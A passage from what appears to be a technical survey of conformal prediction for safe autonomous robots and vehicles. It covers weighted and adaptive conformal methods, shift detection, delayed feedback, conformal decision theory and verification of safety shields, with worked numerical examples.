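An agent's earlier observations influence its actions, which influence what it observes next, so the change can build up over a run. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that suitable weights exist even then. Suppose we know the values of all n + 1 examples but not their order. The weight of an example is the probability that it came last:

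weight of example i = (total probability of the orderings that end with i) / (total probability of all orderings).

If the examples are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely and each weight is 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, calculating the weights requires the probability of each ordering. Twenty frames have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and their probabilities depend on a joint distribution that is usually unknown.

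Prinster and colleagues make the calculation practical for agents that choose their next input with known probabilities, such as a program that decides which protein to test next. If the relationship between input and label stays the same, the unknown part of the distribution cancels out of the formula and only the agent's probabilities remain. The compute needed for the exact calculation still grows quickly with the number of steps, so they approximate it using only the most recent steps.

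In simulated protein design, ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target coverage as the program increasingly chose proteins with high predicted fitness. With a neural network model, the new method kept its coverage for all ten rounds when it accounted for the last three or four steps. It also kept its coverage over 70 rounds of a task in which the agent chose the data points it was most uncertain about. The proof covers exact weights, so the evidence for approximate weights comes from these experiments. Some intervals were infinitely wide, but the researchers could prevent this by restricting how strongly the agent favoured particular inputs.

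The track vehicle chooses its actions but not the images it sees, so its action probabilities are not enough to calculate the weights. If each state looks the same in deployment as in calibration, the unknown image probabilities should cancel, leaving the transition probabilities that the shield already uses. But these depend on the true previous state, which the vehicle does not know during deployment.

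### Calibrating across whole environments

Another way to handle control-based shift is to calibrate over every place the agent might go. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues) does this for a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, and the robot treats everything inside the boxes as occupied. If a box is too small, the robot may walk into the part of the chair that sticks out.

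Each calibration example is an entire room. Mei and colleagues view the room from 400 sampled robot positions and find the smallest margin they must add to the boxes to enclose all the visible parts of the chairs from every position. This margin is the room's score. They calculate scores for 400 simulated rooms and take the threshold from them in the usual way. With 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms, the boxes are then large enough from every sampled position in at least 85% of new rooms.

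The robot's route does not affect this guarantee, because each score already reflects the worst position. The whole-trip calibration described earlier covers only the positions that the vehicle reached on its calibration trips, so its guarantee may not hold if a new decision rule takes the vehicle elsewhere.

Mei and colleagues also calibrated on errors averaged over positions, which gave a margin of 0.05 metres, compared with 0.75 metres for the worst-case method. The averaged version exceeded its permitted error rate at every level they tested. With the larger margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives. A margin of 0.75 metres can block a narrow passage, but some of this space is recovered by treating an area as occupied only if all the robot's successive views mark it as occupied.

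The method requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and everything in them to stay still. It cannot correct for a kind of furniture or lighting that the calibration rooms lack. In the physical tests, Mei and colleagues reused the calibration from simulation and relied on depth measurements, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. For the track vehicle, one calibration example could be a stretch of track with a fallen branch, seen from every distance at which the vehicle might be. A walking person is harder to include because the engineers would have to cover the person's movements too.

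Training a predictor to work in new environments is harder than calibrating a finished one. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that return sets of labels and should rarely omit the true label, whichever label it is, in each of many environments. The paper shows that without some restriction on how environments can differ, no number of training environments can ensure that success carries over to new ones, even for linear predictors with two or more input variables. It gives a guarantee for the case where the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution that differs between environments only in location and scale. The required number of training environments then grows with the square of the number of labels.

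Mei and colleagues need no such restriction because they fix the network first and use the calibration rooms to choose only one number, the margin. The drawback is that a network that performs poorly in new rooms gets a very large margin.

### Detecting a change during operation

None of these methods gives a guarantee for fog that nobody anticipated. Scarbro and Mangal's probability intervals leave some room for changes in how a state looks, but their width depends on the number of calibration images, not on how thick the fog will be. The agent therefore also needs a way to detect that conditions have changed.

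Barber and colleagues cite work that uses conformal prediction to test for exchangeability as data arrive. One such test works like a series of fair bets. For each new frame, the vehicle computes a score that needs no true label, such as one minus the network's highest probability, and ranks it among the scores of all earlier frames. If the frames are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 if the score is in the higher half, or by 0.5 if in the lower half.

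While the frames are exchangeable, these bets break even on average, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If fog puts 90% of the new scores in the higher half, the stake grows by about a third with each frame and typically reaches 100 after about 16 frames. The vehicle can then raise an alarm and switch to its fallback action.

Frames from a single trip are correlated, which the test would also flag as a break in exchangeability. A long tunnel could set off the alarm even if the calibration data included plenty of tunnels. The engineers can avoid this by using one random frame from each trip, but the alarm then takes about 16 trips instead of 16 frames. That may be quick enough for a camera that slowly gets dirty, but not for a sudden bank of fog. For sudden changes, the vehicle could compare each frame with the calibration frames and stop if its score is higher than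 nearly all of them, though this would cause a small, steady rate of false alarms.

A test without labels can also raise an alarm when coverage is fine, since a change that makes the network less confident may only produce larger sets. More dangerously, the test can miss a real loss of coverage. If frost on the lens makes the network confidently classify a blocked track as clear, the scores look normal, the sets contain only "clear", and the test raises no alarm. Only true labels would reveal these misses, so the engineers need to check some frames by hand or with a second sensor for as long as the vehicle is in service.

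## Adjusting the sets while the agent runs

If the vehicle eventually learns the true state in frames it has already acted on, it can use those labels to correct its later sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known way to do this, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI). The agent keeps its calibration scores but replaces the fixed miss rate with a *working miss rate* α(t), which changes after every step:

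α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the set at step t left out the true state and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the working rate, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. If the set contains the true state, the working rate rises slightly.

Suppose the track vehicle has 199 calibration frames, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. The threshold is the score with rank 200 × (1 − α(t)), rounded up. Five steps might go like this:

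| Step | Working miss rate | Rank of threshold | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 190 | covered | 0.0505 |
| 2 | 0.0505 | 190 | covered | 0.0510 |
| 3 | 0.0510 | 190 | missed | 0.0415 |
| 4 | 0.0415 | 192 | covered | 0.0420 |
| 5 | 0.0420 | 192 | covered | 0.0425 |

A miss lowers the rate by 0.0095 and a covered frame raises it by 0.0005, so 19 covered frames offset one miss. The rate stays level in the long run only if one frame in 20 is a miss.

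Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90% and γ = 0.005. They show four stocks on which a fixed miss rate clearly failed. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed method's sets did not cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On all four stocks, ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

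### The long-run bound

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α(T+1) = α(1) + γT × (α − average miss rate),

so the average miss rate differs from α by (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT). The working rate can't drift far. Below 0, the set contains every label, so it can't miss and the rate rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. Each step is smaller than γ, which keeps the rate between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

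|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

For the vehicle, with α(1) = 0.05, the right-hand side is 96/T. But only an excess of misses is dangerous, and the same equation bounds that excess by (α(1) + γ)/(γT), which is 6/T.

| Frames | Largest gap in either direction | Largest excess of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

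At 20 frames the two-sided bound is uninformative, because it is at least 1 and two rates can't differ by more than 1. The one-sided bound still allows a miss rate of 0.35, or seven misses in 20 frames.

The proof is arithmetic and assumes nothing about the data, so the guarantee holds in fog, for correlated frames, and when the agent's own actions change what it sees. But it covers only the average over a whole stream of data, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee.

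### Misses at the dangerous moment

An agent could satisfy the bound without using its camera, by repeatedly returning the full set 19 times and then the empty set once.

ACI itself can fail even when its average miss rate is on target. Suppose the track is clear for 1,000 frames and every set is correct. The working rate climbs to 0.55, so the threshold falls from the 190th smallest calibration score to the 90th. Then a person steps onto the track. The sets could miss the person for 53 frames, until the working rate is back at 0.05. At ten frames a second, that is more than five seconds. The verified stopping rule may not fire once in that time, even though the average miss rate over all 1,053 frames is 5.0%, as intended.

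ACI would produce misses even with a perfect network. After 1,900 frames without an error, the working rate would reach 1 and the set would be empty. ACI corrects the miss rate toward the target from both above and below, but raising it does not benefit a safety-critical agent.

A simple change is to cap the working rate at α. Capping only lowers the rate, so the one-sided bound still holds. It also now applies from any starting point, because the rate is never above α when a window begins. Any W consecutive frames contain at most

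αW + α/γ + 1

misses, whatever the data. For the vehicle this is 0.05W + 6. The disadvantage is that the sets never become smaller than the original calibration would make them, even when the network is doing well.

The engineers can also keep a separate working rate for each true state and update it only on frames that show that state. With α = γ = 0.01 for "person", and enough calibration frames of people, any 20 frames showing a person contain at most two misses. But a single miss may cause an accident, and the whole-run bound described earlier needs a limit on the probability of even one miss, which ACI doesn't provide.

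### When the working rate falls to zero

Five misses in a row lower the vehicle's rate from 0.05 to 0.0025. The threshold would then have to be the 200th of 199 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set includes every possible value and the vehicle stops.

A full set always counts as covered, so the working rate rises by 0.0005 per frame. After five frames the vehicle gets a finite threshold again, whether or not the fog has lifted. If that threshold produces another miss, the vehicle gets 19 full sets before the next finite threshold. In permanent fog, with a network that is always wrong, it would repeatedly stop for 19 frames and risk a false belief on the 20th, and its coverage would be 95%.

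The program should not treat a full set as evidence that perception has recovered. While the set is full, the program can freeze the working rate and compute in the background the sets that the original threshold would have produced. The vehicle can resume once later labels show that those sets are reliable again, or once a person clears it. Freezing keeps the rate lower than the ordinary update would, so the limit on misses still holds, but the vehicle may need help to start moving again.

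### Where the labels come from

ACI needs feedback on whether each set contained the true label. A short-range scanner on the vehicle might provide this by identifying the obstacle accurately, but only after the decision to brake. Staff could also label the recorded video. Either source may be late, incomplete or wrong.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses what happens when labels arrive late. If each frame's label arrives in time to adjust the set ten frames later, the updates split into ten separate sequences. Frame 1 affects frames 11, 21 and so on, but not frame 12. Each sequence must adjust to a change separately, and the long-run bound becomes ten times as large, 0.096 instead of 0.0096 over 10,000 frames. In the example where five misses produced a full set, the vehicle could now miss 50 frames in a row.

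How much a delay matters also depends on how long conditions last. A one-second delay matters little in fog that lasts an hour, but it makes feedback about half a second of glare arrive too late to help. El Halabi and Brandt tested this idea on simulated series of 7,000 steps with delays of up to 40 steps. When each error resembled the one before, the ratio of the delay to the time this resemblance took to fade predicted performance well. The ratio was a weaker predictor when the spread of the errors varied in clusters or the series switched between regimes. They also measured the worst gap from the target over any 100 or 250 consecutive steps, which would expose clusters of misses that an overall average hides.

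Some labels may never arrive. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends ACI to a robot that receives each label only with some probability. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also gives a method that keeps long-run coverage when feedback is intermittent. One correction is to divide each update by the probability of receiving its label, so an agent that sees one label in ten takes steps ten times as large. This works if the chance of receiving a label doesn't depend on whether the set contained the true label.

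For the vehicle it probably would. When it stops for a branch, whoever removes the branch can report what was there, but perhaps nobody reports anything when it wrongly concludes "clear" and passes close to a person. If the program counts the lack of a report as success, it will become less careful after its worst errors.

The problem is milder when the agent learns that its set missed the true label, even if it doesn't learn what that label was. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a document search in which the user can point out the right document only if the set contains it. ACI can still update in this case, because its update depends only on whether the set contained the right document. Ge and colleagues' method assumes that examples are independent and come from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction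 with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the agent never learns whether a set it acted on was right. At each step the agent either returns a set or, at random, asks for the true label. Over a million steps it would ask about 1% of the time. With 11 candidate thresholds, the paper's theorem then implies that expected coverage is at most about 4.1 percentage points below a level the designer chooses, counting every question as a miss. Over 10,000 steps the possible shortfall is about 19 points. The proof also requires the sequence of inputs and labels to be fixed in advance. A vehicle whose actions determine what it sees next violates that assumption, though ACI's bound holds without it.

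Labels can also be wrong, a case that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies. If in 2% of frames the scanner misreports whether the set missed, ACI controls the reported miss rate, but the real rate can be two percentage points higher. This error is small for a 5% target but very large for a 0.1% target.

### What later versions fix

The step size γ is hard to choose. A large step lets the method react quickly but makes the sets swing between too small and too large, while a very small step is almost the same as using a fixed miss rate. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently done well.

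With the cap in place, raising the step size γ from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the vehicle's allowance of extra misses from six to two. But with the larger step, a single miss at a working rate of 0.05 is enough to produce a full set.

Other methods shrink the steps over time. The threshold then settles in stable conditions, but the agent responds slowly to a late change. If γ starts at 0.01 and is divided by the square root of the number of frames, it is 0.0001 after 10,000 frames. It would then take more than 500 misses to bring the vehicle's working rate from 0.05 to zero.

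Other methods give guarantees for every window of time, not only from the start of the run. These guarantees usually limit *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold for that window. If no useful threshold works in a stretch of fog, a method can have low regret and still miss often. The capped version of ACI limits the misses themselves, though it may have to return many full sets to do so.

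Control-style methods are based on engineering controllers such as thermostats. A *proportional* term moves the threshold after each result, much as ACI moves the miss rate. An *integral* term adds a correction based on the total excess of misses so far, and this correction grows steeply as the total approaches a limit. The integral term can correct a persistent error that small steps would correct too slowly.

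### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the prediction set and adjust the agent's behaviour directly. A single number θ sets how boldly the agent acts, and the agent updates it from the losses it observes:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

where each loss is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest acceptable average loss and η is the step size. For the track vehicle, θ could be the speed limit as a share of top speed, and the loss could be 1 whenever the vehicle comes within two metres of a person. A frame in which the network confuses a distant person with a branch then costs nothing, because it leads to no loss.

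The guarantee requires the decisions to be *eventually safe*. There must be a cautious setting θ_safe such that, if the agent stays at or below it for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most ε. Then, after T steps,

average loss ≤ ε + ((θ(1) − θ_safe)/η + K)/T.

If the loss counts misses and θ is ACI's working rate, then θ_safe is 0 and K is 1, and the formula gives the excess of 6/T found earlier. For a vehicle that starts at half speed and needs 30 frames to brake, with η = 0.05, the excess can be up to 40/T.

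A full prediction set always ensures coverage, but there may be no safe action. For example, if a person walks up to the stopped vehicle, the loss is 1 in every frame and the condition fails. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the same theory, under the same condition, to several agents that learn the truth after a delay.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy area in a recorded video. The robot had to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. They compared it with a robot that used ACI, with a target coverage of 99%, and planned around the resulting sets:

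| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | 4.58 m | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | no |
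| Always cautious | none | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | no |

The controller was faster than ACI and avoided collisions when the step was large enough. But every planner met the two-metre average, including the one that ignored people, so the guarantee does not explain why some planners avoided collisions. The evidence that they did comes from one scene.

The ACI robot failed in two ways. Sometimes its sets grew too late for it to swerve. At other times they became so large that no path was left, so it stood still and pedestrians walked into it. The pedestrians came from a recording and couldn't step aside, which probably exaggerates the second problem.

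In Lekeufack and colleagues' factory example, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and the controller sets the belt's speed. An average fits this case better because a dropped item does about the same harm whenever it is dropped. In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the controller kept failed grasps within the 5% target and did as well as a method that was given the hidden failure rates.

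Adjusting the decision directly has a further drawback for a verified decision layer, because it gives the agent a setting for its boldness but no belief about the world. A guard such as `B clear` then has nothing to test. The two approaches can work together if θ only influences the choice among actions the shield allows.

### Tests in crowds

The most recent of these robot tests, *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), checks each plan against sets that change during the run. It predicts where pedestrians will be over the next 12 steps and uses a proportional-integral method to adjust an error margin for each step. The planner proposes a path, treating the margins as preferences. A separate check accepts the path only if it keeps the required distance from every predicted position, margin included. If the path fails, the robot checks a small library of alternatives, such as slowing down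 or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

Their bound limits the share of steps with too little clearance to at most the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, the share of steps in which the robot lost track of a pedestrian, and the share with no certified action. Including the last share is more honest than assuming that braking is safe, but none of their tables gives it. The time-dependent term shrinks very slowly. If the constant in its formula is 1, the term is about 0.17 after 10,000 steps and still 0.11 after a million.

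In simulations with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians and three patterns of movement, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%, with ten runs per setting. A separate test with eight pedestrians moving in all directions compared ways of adjusting the margins:

| Adjustment | Reached goal | Collided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Proportional only | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
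| Proportional and integral | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

ACI's margins repeatedly became infinite, leaving the planner without a path. The robots that kept moving reached their goals but collided more often, although with ten runs each the difference would be a single run. The full method's collision rate in the same setting is 10% in the main comparison and 20% here, so small differences mean little. The integral term added almost nothing to the proportional one. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no success or collision figures for it.

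*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) objects that adaptive methods need a long warm-up among people before their guarantee is useful. The 96/T bound supports this objection for short trips. The paper's alternative is to simulate how people would respond to each new plan and recompute the sets before the robot moves.

The shield most similar to those described earlier is in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Their robot rebuilds its shield at every step, removing actions that could bring it too close to the predicted positions of pedestrians. They tested it on recorded pedestrian movements and report that it maintained its safety level with up to hundreds of moving agents.

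In Sheng and colleagues' worked example, the margin is the largest of the last 30 prediction errors and the step size is 0.0008. Starting from the example's working rate, it would take 23 misses in a row before the rate required a margin larger than that maximum, so nearly all the adaptation comes from replacing old errors with new ones. They also state the coverage as a probability at every step, which ACI's long-run bound does not establish.

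### Verifying a rule for every set

The engineers don't have to verify the rules again when the threshold changes during the run, because the earlier check that every possible set leads to a safe action does not depend on the threshold. If the rules pass this check, the vehicle can take a forbidden action only when its set misses the true state. The set misses in at most a fraction α + 6/T of frames, and this bound does not assume exchangeability.

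The proof has to cover sets that the original threshold could never produce. At α = 0.1 the vehicle's set was never empty, but ACI without a cap can make it empty. After several misses, the full set will appear even in good light. The engineers should include all eight subsets of the three labels in the proof and test the alarm for the empty set.

They should also let the set change arbitrarily from one frame to the next. A model checker can do this by branching over the eight sets at every step, as it does over sensor reports. This may expose a fault in plans with several actions. The reasoning cycle tests a guard when it selects a plan, so a plan that begins with the set {clear} may still be moving the vehicle after the set has changed to {clear, person}. Either each plan should contain a single movement, or the program should test the guard again before each movement. Guo and colleagues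 check all 12 steps of a path, but their theorem covers only the first step, after which the robot plans again.

The update rule is simple enough to include in the model. With the cap and 199 calibration frames, the vehicle's working rate is always a multiple of 0.0005 between −0.0045 and 0.05, so it has 110 possible values. A model checker can search them all and confirm that, with immediate and correct labels, there are never more than five misses in a row or six in any 20 frames. The same search can test the code that handles late labels. That code must compare each label with the set the vehicle used, not with one rebuilt from the current threshold.

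The possible sets for a numerical quantity such as position can't all be listed, but a proof that holds for one error limit also holds for smaller ones. Waite and colleagues verify a controller for fixed limits on the perception error. Engineers could use the same analysis to find limits under which the run is still safe, and store them with the controller. While the adaptive margins stay within those limits, the proof covers every set the agent can receive. If a margin exceeds its limit, the proof no longer applies, and the agent has to switch to a fallback that the engineers have verified for larger errors.
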